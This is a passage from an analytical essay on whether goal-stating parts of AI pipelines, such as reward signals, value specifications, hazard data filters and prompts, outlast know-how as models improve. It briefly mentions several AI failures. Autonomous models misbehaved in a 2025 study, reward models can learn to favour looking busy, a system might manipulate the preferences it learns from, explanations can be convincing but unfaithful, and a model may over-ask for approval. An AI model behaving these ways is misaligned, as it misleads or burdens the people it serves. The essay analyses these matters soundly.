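However, the written goals had only moved to the instructions for the contractors who compared the clips. For the robot called Hopper, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The racing game *Enduro* was listed twice, once with the goal of passing as many cars as possible and once with the goal of staying level with them. The game was the same in both cases, so the agent could learn which way to drive only from the contractors' judgments.

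The judges also passed on know-how. An agent exploring *Enduro* at random rarely overtakes, so one trained on the game's own score learned slowly. The judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices did better. A different learning algorithm, DQN, got comparable results from the score alone. The judges' choices made up for a weak learning algorithm, much as the thirst penalty did for the hungry agent.

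The judges also had to keep making comparisons as training went on. When the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning, agents playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over. As an agent improves, it gets into situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and someone has to judge those too.

### What behaviour leaves open

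Contractors comparing clips are trying to communicate a goal, but inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do anyway. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published use so far, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery without anyone having to write those trade-offs down, and recommendations based on it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

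Data can do this for routes, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't do it for everything people care about. They model a person as a reward function, R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because one can always suppose that the planner ignores the reward and simply does what the person does.

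Take someone who can either stay late at the office or go home, and who always stays. At least four explanations fit:

| Value of staying | Value of going home | How the person chooses | Predicted behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | Takes the better option | Stays |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Stays |
| 0 | 0 | Stays, whatever the values | Stays |
| −1 | 1 | Stays, whatever the values | Stays |

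The second explanation is perverse, but the last is plausible. Plenty of people stay late out of habit or worry and wish they didn't.

The difference matters to an assistant deciding whether to order this person a taxi home. If it guesses wrong, the person can lose 2, the gap between 1 and −1. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whether the person wants to stay or go, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, without assumptions about the planner, nothing rules out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

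A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the pair produced by the shortest computer program. The program for the person who wants to go home and takes the worse option is barely longer than the program for the sensible person, because it only adds two minus signs. The person who wants nothing and stays regardless also needs only a short program, since any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains little else.

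A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour explanations that nobody believes. This is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. It also requires assuming a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The near-tie in simplicity between a reward function and its exact opposite depends on the assumption about the language but not on the conjecture.

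Economists face a related problem even when they assume that people choose rationally. For ten situations with two possible actions in each, Rawat and Rust count 10 independent numbers in the behaviour and 211 in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it. They also give a trivial solution that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone stays late on 80% of evenings, staying gets −0.22 and leaving gets −1.61. In the standard model, where choice probabilities depend exponentially on value, these rewards predict staying on exactly 80% of evenings, but they only restate the behaviour on a logarithmic scale.

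In practice, researchers get past this by assuming part of the answer. Analysts of professional tennis assume that a server wants to win the game, then use the direction of serves to infer what the server believes about the chances of winning. Researchers studying route choice assume instead that travellers mostly choose the routes they prefer, and infer the preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses using cases where people's rewards are already known to learn how they choose, but someone then has to supply those rewards. The inferences depend on these assumptions, which can be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard models of choice.

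Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used includes one such assumption, that the judges' mistakes are random. If judges were consistently impressed by a robot that looked busy, the reward model would therefore be trained to score looking busy as something people want.

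Behaviour isn't the only evidence of someone's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has, if they knew what the symbols in it referred to.

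A language model also has more evidence to learn from, because its training text is full of people saying what they want and calling their own and other people's choices mistakes. It may well learn from this the assumptions that let people understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore a poor reason to think that machines can't learn human values in practice. But that text is human testimony, and somebody still has to decide whether the system should act on it and whose testimony it should use.

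So an objective does need an outside standard, which can be as little as a sentence to contractors and an assumption about their mistakes. Only the top objective is protected from being learned away. Once the shop has chosen quiet weeks as its objective, it can score a list of criteria for good replies by how well they predict quiet weeks, and a model can learn the list, as happens with learned rubrics.

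### Could a machine work out the ethics?

Perhaps people don't need to supply the top-level standard either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one alternative indirect normativity. *Superintelligence 14*, a summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as specifying a way to find out what we value, rather than the values themselves, and leaving the hard intellectual work to the AI. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of asking what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to being who they wish to be.

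Adam Ford uses the bitter lesson to support this approach, arguing that hand-written ethics may lose to learned ethics as hand-written features lost to learned ones. The comparison has some merit, because a list of moral principles records what its writers understood when they wrote it, much as Deep Blue's features recorded what experts understood about chess in 1997. A list from 1850 would contain principles that few people now accept, and the same may eventually be true of ours.

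Learned chess evaluations replaced hand-written ones because they won more games, and ethics has no agreed equivalent of winning. If a system concluded that most of what people care about is worthless, its developers would have to decide whether it had discovered something or gone wrong. They couldn't settle this with a test, because they would disagree about what the test should measure.

Observation also can't settle some of the choices in the procedure. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would keep the family farm. Under one procedure, she learns every relevant fact and then states what she wants. A second procedure is the same, except that any wish resting on guilt is first removed. She might keep the farm under the first and sell it under the second. Each result would correctly describe what she would want under its conditions, and no further fact about her determines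 which conditions count. Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include, what to do when people still disagree after reflecting, and when the reflecting should stop.

A procedure for finding values is therefore itself a goal component, though a more abstract one. Yudkowsky presents his proposal as a description of the objective. An AI could choose the procedure, but it would need a standard for choosing, which raises the same problem.

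This reply works, but it weakens the hypothesis considerably. If a developer adopted such a procedure and it succeeded, one paragraph could replace a hundred pages of principles, leaving one goal component where there had been hundreds. Relative to that paragraph, the principles would be know-how, because they would only be guesses at what the procedure would find.

People don't have to supply even the paragraph, since another model could. The resulting system might be just as capable, but there would be no particular reason for it to serve people. Developers drop know-how when doing so improves results by a measure they already accept. Leaving people out of the choice of goals need not hurt performance, so people will keep that role only if they insist on it. David Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that adapt to users' feedback is one way to keep people involved without a fixed, hand-written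 reward.

### Does a fixed statement of values have a ceiling?

The goal statement that survives might still not be good enough. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function, written principles or a learned model of preferences, is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three problems from philosophy.

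One reason goals may not be learned away like know-how is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which also underlies Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A record that someone chose answer A over answer B doesn't show whether the choice came from conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, let alone whether it was right. Another reason is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single score could rank every outcome correctly. Spizzirri points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless gives it conflicting goals without resolving the conflict.

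The remaining problem is that a widely used system changes what the words in its instructions mean. Suppose a developer trains a model to be transparent, meaning it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the model becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either that an explanation is clear or that it is faithful to the model's reasoning, and the developer never had to choose between the two before.

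Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies interfere with each other. Collecting more data about choices doesn't help if the data reflect conflicting values. Keeping several objectives separate avoids a single score, but the system must still weigh them to pick an action, and data about choices can't determine the weights. The objectives also go out of date. Spizzirri blames closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Regular retraining, on this view, only replaces an old snapshot with a newer one. A system with an open specification would keep revising its values, and even the concepts behind them, as it interacts with people.

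Spizzirri's claim is about whether fixed statements are adequate, not whether they persist, and inadequate documents can last a long time. Many countries have constitutions whose drafters couldn't have imagined their present use, and people amend and reinterpret them rather than abandon them. If Spizzirri is right, developers who rely on written principles will have to rewrite them often, but that wouldn't displace the principles. Spizzirri also accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that someone monitors. Even an open system would get its values partly from people, through their arguments with it and responses to it, so people might keep their role in supplying values even if a fixed document lost its own.

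The case for the ceiling itself is suggestive but incomplete. Conflicts between values are no easier for an open system, because it must also act and therefore choose, as Spizzirri concedes. Spizzirri's main empirical support is a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which models given tools and autonomy misbehaved more than standard evaluations had predicted. Closure could explain that, but so could training that included too few such situations, and the study didn't compare closed systems with open ones. Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that every closed approach must fail, and leaves designing and testing an open one to later papers.

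A capable reader may also need less guidance than the transparency example suggests. An employee told to be transparent would normally realize that a convincing but false explanation defeats the purpose, even if no rule covered the case. A capable model could probably realize this too, though it might still not give the faithful explanation.

### Knowing what people want and being directed at it

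Knowledge of what people want can serve any purpose. A good con artist, for example, knows exactly what the victim wants. Models can get better at predicting people's wishes, as they can at predicting anything else, because people's actual reactions provide a training signal. By the substitution test, this knowledge is know-how.

The reward model for backflips contains information about the judges' preferences, but somebody has to decide how to use it. If only the sign of the model's output were reversed, the same training would produce a robot that avoids whatever the judges liked, even though the network would contain just as much information about their preferences.

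Direction can go wrong more subtly when a system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like what they bought. A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences could find it easier to change them instead, and it might predict the results perfectly. Counting this as a failure requires a standard for which changes in a person are legitimate, and the person's later behaviour can't provide it.

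As models learn more about what people want, developers may need to spell out much less. If the shop's model knew the owner well enough, "do what the owner would want" could replace the warm tone, the refund limit and perhaps the seven quiet days. That instruction would still leave gaps, because the owner hasn't decided everything. If the owner has never thought about whether to refund a customer who lied about a broken vase but is plainly short of money, the owner may not have a preference. A model could predict what the owner would say if asked and act on that, but the owner wouldn't have made the decision.

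Any system meant to serve people therefore needs some human input about ends, but that input needs no particular form or length. It can be a reward function, an instruction to the people comparing clips, a decision about whose choices to learn from, or a paragraph describing how to find out what people value. The argument also gives no reason to expect lower-level goal components to outlast know-how. If the rest of the prompt can be scored against the owner's decision about what counts as success, a model can learn to write it, including the parts that state goals.

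## Are data filters being learned away?

Filters on training text are a fair test of the argument because a developer can measure a filter's effect by comparing a model trained on the text it keeps with one trained on all the text. Quality filters remove badly written pages, and hazard filters remove pages that teach dangerous skills. Both can run on nearly the same code, so if one kind outlasts the other as models grow, the likely reason is their different purposes.

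### From rules to learned filters

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The copy that researchers prepared for the DCLM project holds 240 trillion tokens of text from before 2023. It contains articles and discussions, but also navigation menus, error messages and many duplicate pages.

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. C4, a cleaned English dataset, excludes lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark. The training data for the Gopher language model excludes documents that repeated too many of their own lines or phrases. Other developers train a classifier on examples of good and bad text and use it to score the rest. DCLM-Baseline, a dataset made this way, keeps only about 1% of the original crawl. Its classifier was run on text that had already passed the hand-written rules, so it added to the rules rather than replacing them.

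Rules and classifiers depend on someone's idea of what good text looks like. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, instead trained a filter on how text affects a model.

The filter is a small network that scores each piece of text, and the score determines how much that text counts in training. In a batch of three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the documents would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight. The researchers train a language model for a few steps on the weighted text, then measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token, on text held back from training. They calculate how a small change in each score would have changed that loss, and adjust the filter to give higher scores to text that lowered it.

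The team trained the filter alongside eight language models of 400 million parameters, then used it to choose text for new models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. It worked best when it discarded 75% of the Pile, a collection with little prior filtering, but only 10% of C4. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons with the same datasets unfiltered. In the best case, a model trained on filtered text matched the unfiltered result with 46.6% less compute, though training the filter had itself used more than half as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model. Much of the text the filter rejected, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long tables of numbers, would also look bad to a person.

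Calian and colleagues say they aim to let people specify the result they want from training rather than how to get it. That is close to the hypothesis, but their results also show that hand-written rules can outperform a learned filter. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% after training on a lightly filtered version of C4, and 36.9% when DataRater had filtered that text further. A model of the same size trained on the standard C4, which is filtered with hand-written rules, scored 50.3%.

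This comparison is a little unfair to DataRater, because the researchers trained it to help models predict more of the same lightly filtered text, not to improve their common sense. When they scored a filter on conversations that people had selected, it favoured forums, podcasts and the question-and-answer site Quora. The person who picks the held-back text used for scoring therefore still decides what the filter is for.

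These experiments don't settle whether filters help larger models less. On the Pile, DataRater reduced the loss by 0.23 for the smallest model and by only 0.05 for the largest. But on HellaSwag, its benefit grew from 0.5 percentage points for the smallest model to 4.7 for the largest.

### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the question directly. They asked how good a model each dataset could produce if compute were no object. For a dataset D, they looked for the lowest loss over every model size M and every number of training steps N:

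L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N).

They couldn't afford to train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They filtered the smallest pool in five ways.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of pool | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
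| Repetition | Documents without too much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three of these filters and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents, minus duplicates, that a quality classifier scores highly | 2.1% | 14 million |

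The researchers averaged each model's loss on three sets of text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), and Cosmopedia (text written by a language model).

With long enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of its five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. That loss is equivalent to choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens. For models with 15 million parameters, unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to overtake four of the five filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

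The filtered sets probably lost because they ran out of new text. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered pool about 15 times and the RefinedWeb version about 115 times, and repeating text brings less and less benefit. A developer with little compute can't use everything, so it makes sense to pick the best pages. With plenty of compute, the model has already learned most of what the best pages contain and can still learn from the rest.

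DCLM-Baseline's 14 million tokens might have been too few for a fair comparison, so the team repeated the test with 100 million. The unfiltered pool still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

### Shuffled words and random strings

To test how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues made two kinds of junk text. They shuffled the words within web documents from outside the pool. They also invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random.

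Shuffled text made the 15-million-parameter model worse at every dose tested. The 330-million-parameter model became better with shuffled text than without it after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception was the largest dose, eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, but that model was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", and a large model can apparently learn from that. The random strings contained nothing to learn, but they also did less harm as models grew.

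The benefit of shuffled text disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first token of each document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the words that follow will be in order.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a much simpler learner, which predicts an output by multiplying the input by a matrix of rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns that the matrix can hold. The training data mix several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, so the learner can tell them apart. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest error the learner can reach is

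noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose the junk has a pattern of strength 3 and the useful text has a separate pattern of strength 2. A learner of rank 1 does best overall by learning the junk pattern, which leaves an error of 4 on the useful text. Filtering out the junk would remove that error. But a learner of rank 2 can learn both patterns, so filtering would make no difference.

This explains why a large model can tolerate junk, but not why shuffled text helped. It also works only if the model can tell junk from good text, which it can't do with well-written falsehoods. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" looks like a true sentence, and Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn it after enough repetitions.

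An appendix to the paper treats a trained model as if it took a vote among similar passages in its training data. On that view, a filter helps when it keeps a larger share of the right passages than of the wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the passages on some question are right, and a filter keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones. The proportion that are right then rises to 88%. If 90% had been right to begin with, the filter would help less, raising the proportion only to 98%.

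The researchers believe that Common Crawl contains relatively little harmful falsehood. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, no pages contradicted the right answer. This was a brief check, and exam facts are probably a favourable sample, since a subject that attracts conspiracy theories could have many more pages that contradict the right answer.

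### How far off is removal?

The pools in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than the web, and unfiltered text took longer to overtake RefinedWeb as the pool grew. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it did so after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but needed about ten passes through the 10-billion-token pool. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the larger pool.

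Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to all 240 trillion tokens, assuming either 600 tokens of training per parameter or four passes through the text. Under both assumptions, the crossover comes near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030, which is still a tenth of what the crossover requires.

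Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so these estimates imply particular model sizes. With 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and would go through the text 42 times. With four passes, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. The two calculations give the same compute for very different models, and both extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested.

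The claim that developers will stop using quality filters is therefore a forecast. Mohri and colleagues still call filtering the standard approach, and they expect it to matter wherever compute is the bottleneck. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may also keep their filters, because low-quality data harmed small models most.

Synthetic text, which models write for use in training, could also delay the crossover. If developers can generate as much clean text as they like, they have less need for the web text that filters discard. But Calian and colleagues expect synthetic text to need filtering too, because it can be repetitive or biased. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or that it persists after post-training.

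Even if developers deleted every quality filter, somebody would still have to choose the text used to judge the model. Mohri and colleagues chose three sets, and two of them, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, were produced by filtering. The punctuation rule did not affect the unfiltered training text, but it had helped shape the C4 text used to judge the models. If the researchers had judged models by how well they predicted navigation menus, the unfiltered pool would probably have won much sooner. Know-how about training a model could therefore disappear while a preference for tidy, educational English remained, even though nobody had written that preference down as a goal.

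### Filters that keep a model ignorant

If anything, a hazard filter becomes more necessary as models get better at learning, because a model that can learn from shuffled words will also learn whatever the web contains about making pathogens. The decision to leave that knowledge out counts as goal-stating under the substitution test.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how well data filters work as models grow. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted a model with as little knowledge of medicine as possible that still kept its knowledge of biology.

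They first labelled individual tokens as medical or not, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score the whole training set.

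Rathi and Radford used the scores in three ways. Document filtering dropped whole documents. Loss masking kept the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so a document on vaccine funding might lose its medical phrases but keep its discussion of economics.

They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the compute to match the document-filtered model on medical text, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with token removal. Both compute gaps grew with scale. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and one of them wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering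 lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

Someone who has the weights can train the missing knowledge back in. With the largest models, however, this took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for making a trained model forget. Token removal also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model that has never encountered a subject to have trouble recognising it.

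The penalty grew because filtered models improved more slowly with scale than unfiltered models did. They still improved, so a large filtered model can know more medicine than a small unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford point out that the trend could also reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from search results while working on a task. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. The shuffled-word experiment also shows how much a large model can learn from text that looks nearly useless. In Rathi and Radford's tests, even small increases in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but the models then lost more of their harmless knowledge. Their labels also came from models far more capable than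 the ones they were training, and a developer at the frontier may not have a stronger model to do the labelling.

A hazard filter is a mixed component, but most of it is know-how. The decision to keep medical knowledge out of a model is a goal. The labelling procedure is a means to that goal, and Rathi and Radford chose its numerical thresholds mostly by inspection. They suggest that future filters could directly estimate how much each passage contributes to the unwanted ability, much as DataRater does for general learning. A trained part would then replace the hand-built detector, but people would still decide what knowledge to exclude. The hypothesis predicts that only this decision will last.

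### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually direct measurement of its own filter's effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that outsiders can download and modify). The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training.

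As Moonshot increased post-training, its model became better at breaking into software. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to take control of each program.

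Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of these tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The late timing may explain part of this. According to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Moonshot didn't repeat K3's pre-training. K3 therefore still had whatever it had learned about hacking from its original training text, whereas Rathi and Radford filtered their data before training began. Hacking is also hard to separate from programming. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in the Linux kernel knows much of what an attacker needs to know, so training on general coding tasks probably improved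 K3's hacking too.

The modest effect may still have been enough for Moonshot's purpose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower than that, but would have scored higher without the data cuts. This goal allows more hacking ability each time a competitor releases a stronger model, so Moonshot could keep it for years while removing less and less data.

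### Same code, different prospects

Quality filters become less useful as compute grows relative to the supply of text. But as models learn more from less text, hazard filters become more necessary, unless they stop working or developers find a better way to prevent misuse. A company that keeps its weights private can also monitor users and block requests, while one that publishes them has fewer alternatives to filtering.

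This contrast between quality filters and hazard filters fits the hypothesis, since they work in the same way but have different prospects depending on their purpose. But those prospects are only forecasts, because developers still use both kinds. The contrast might also be explained by compute instead of goals, since quality filters save compute and hazard filters aren't meant to.

The English filter is hard to classify as goal-stating or know-how. Mohri and colleagues tested it as a quality filter. It removed 72% of the pool, and large models trained for long enough on the rest predicted English text less well than models trained on the whole pool. Either text in other languages helped with English, or the filter had mistakenly removed useful English pages. For a developer who only wants the best possible English, the filter is know-how that enough compute would make unnecessary.

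Another developer might want a model that works only in English, perhaps because nobody at the company can check its answers in Thai. The same filter would then implement a decision about what the product is for, and no amount of compute would make that decision unnecessary. Judging by GPT-2's French, though, the filter might not implement it very well. A third developer, who wants an assistant for the whole world, would have no use for the filter.

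DataRater also learned to favour English, without any such rule. When researchers trained it on the Pile, which is more than 97% English, it gave low scores to text in other languages. They wanted to make training more efficient, and the preference came from the dataset. A developer who deleted the English filter but still compared models only on English text could also end up favouring English without deciding to.

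## What has happened to prompts and agent scaffolding as models improved?

If better models make know-how unnecessary, it should disappear from prompts and scaffolding sooner than from the selection of training data. A developer can cut a line from a prompt and rerun the tests the same afternoon, but changing a data filter means training a model again. OpenAI publishes prompting advice with most of its new models, so the changes are easy to follow from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in late 2026. Over that period, the company increasingly told developers to describe the result they want instead of listing a fixed sequence of steps. But it also kept adding advice about method, and some instructions that looked obsolete became useful again with a later model.

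### Procedures for GPT-5

*GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) includes blocks of text that developers can paste into an agent's prompt. One block covers how to gather context before editing code. It gives a goal, to get enough context fast, and then a method. The model should start broad, run several narrower searches in parallel, and stop once about 70% of the top results point to the same place. If the results conflict, it should run one more batch and then go ahead. A stricter version allows at most two tool calls.

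By the substitution test, most of this is know-how, because a more capable model would know how to search a codebase. The limit of two tool calls is closer to a goal, because it depends on how long the developer will let users wait and how much a search may cost. A model wouldn't know either just from being good at searching.

The guide also describes an early case of know-how becoming outdated. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had told earlier models to be thorough and get the full picture before acting. GPT-5 already did this by default, and the old instruction made it search repeatedly on small tasks when it already had enough information. Cursor softened the instruction but kept it. It also added details about its product, such as that users can undo or reject an edit, and found that the model then interrupted people less often.

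For several months after that, OpenAI's advice became more procedural. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes rules for a to-do list that the model keeps while it works. The list should have two to five items, with exactly one in progress, and the model should never make more than about eight tool calls without updating it. *Using GPT-5.4* includes a three-pass research routine in which the model writes three to six sub-questions, searches each one and follows up one or two leads, then resolves the contradictions and writes the answer. It also includes instructions to check whether an action depends on an earlier lookup, and to try another search when the first returns nothing.

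In the same GPT-5.4 guide, OpenAI recommends trying three of these blocks before raising the model's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it thinks before it answers. Hand-written procedure was therefore a substitute for computation. Kotha and colleagues write that instructions to plan matter more when GPT-5 runs with minimal reasoning, because the model does less planning of its own. This is what we would expect from the bitter lesson, but it also gives developers who want fast, cheap answers a reason to keep their procedures.

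### From steps to outcomes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which Willison (2026) linked to on 25 April, changed the emphasis. It recommends what OpenAI calls outcome-first prompts, which state the desired result and let the model choose how to reach it.

Its example of what to avoid lists a long sequence of steps: inspect A, inspect B, compare every field, think through the exceptions, choose a tool, call it, and explain the whole process. Its recommended example, for a customer service agent, states the goal of resolving the customer's issue from end to end and then lists the criteria for success. The model must use the policy and account data to decide whether the customer is eligible, complete any permitted action before replying, and report what it did and any remaining obstacles. If evidence is missing, it should ask for the smallest missing piece.

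OpenAI explains that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra steps can add noise or keep the model from finding a better approach. The guide suggests a template with seven parts: role, personality, goal, success criteria, constraints, output and stop rules. No part is reserved for a procedure, so the template comes close to Khattab's separation of the task from the method.

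OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends that developers moving older applications to the new model start with the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do, and cut detailed steps unless the product requires that exact path. Two other recommended cuts remove neither a goal nor know-how from the pipeline. Developers can delete the current date, because the model already has it. They can also delete the definition of the output format and use Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the answer fit a given format. If an accounts program needs every reply to include a refund amount, that requirement is a goal component. The developer still writes it, but in the format given to Structured Outputs instead of the prompt, so counting lines in the prompt would wrongly record a goal as lost.

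OpenAI still gives some advice on method. For ordinary questions, it suggests one broad search with short, distinctive keywords, and another only under listed conditions, such as a missing date or a request for a complete list. The advice on keywords is know-how, but the conditions are harder to classify because they partly reflect how much evidence the developer considers enough. For coding agents, OpenAI also wants developers to be explicit about testing and about delegating work to other agents.

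### Leaner prompts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* dates from 9 July, according to *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026). It reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, while cutting total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks.

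The comparison was between configurations with longer and leaner system prompts. OpenAI attributes this kind of gain to removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, but doesn't report holding the goal text constant. It also doesn't say how many tasks or runs were involved, or whether the gain is relative, which would raise a score of 60 to between 66 and 69, or in percentage points, which would raise it to between 70 and 75.

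Without a fixed goal text, we can't tell from the figures whether deleting know-how caused the improvement. If a prompt tells an agent three times to ask before deleting files, removing two of the repetitions shortens the prompt and keeps the goal, but doesn't test the effect of deleting know-how. Such cuts may have produced some of the gain, because OpenAI warns that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions.

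Vaughan nevertheless uses the figures to support replacing steps with outcomes, and gives before-and-after versions of a coding agent's standing instructions as an example. The old file has eight numbered steps, one of which is to write tests before the implementation. The new file has no numbered steps, but it lists "test-first" as a constraint and forbids any implementation without a failing test. Unless the team values writing tests first for its own sake, the constraint supplies the same know-how as the old step.

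OpenAI recommends keeping domain context, hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. It also recommends keeping examples and style guidance that "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". Any know-how that still improves results can stay because it corrects a measured gap. To find out what still helps, OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests.

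One deletion in the guide is a small example of the bitter lesson, because general computation replaces a written instruction about method. GPT-5.6 has a pro mode, which uses more computation on a request before returning a single answer. With that mode on, developers don't need to tell the model to think harder or to generate several candidate answers.

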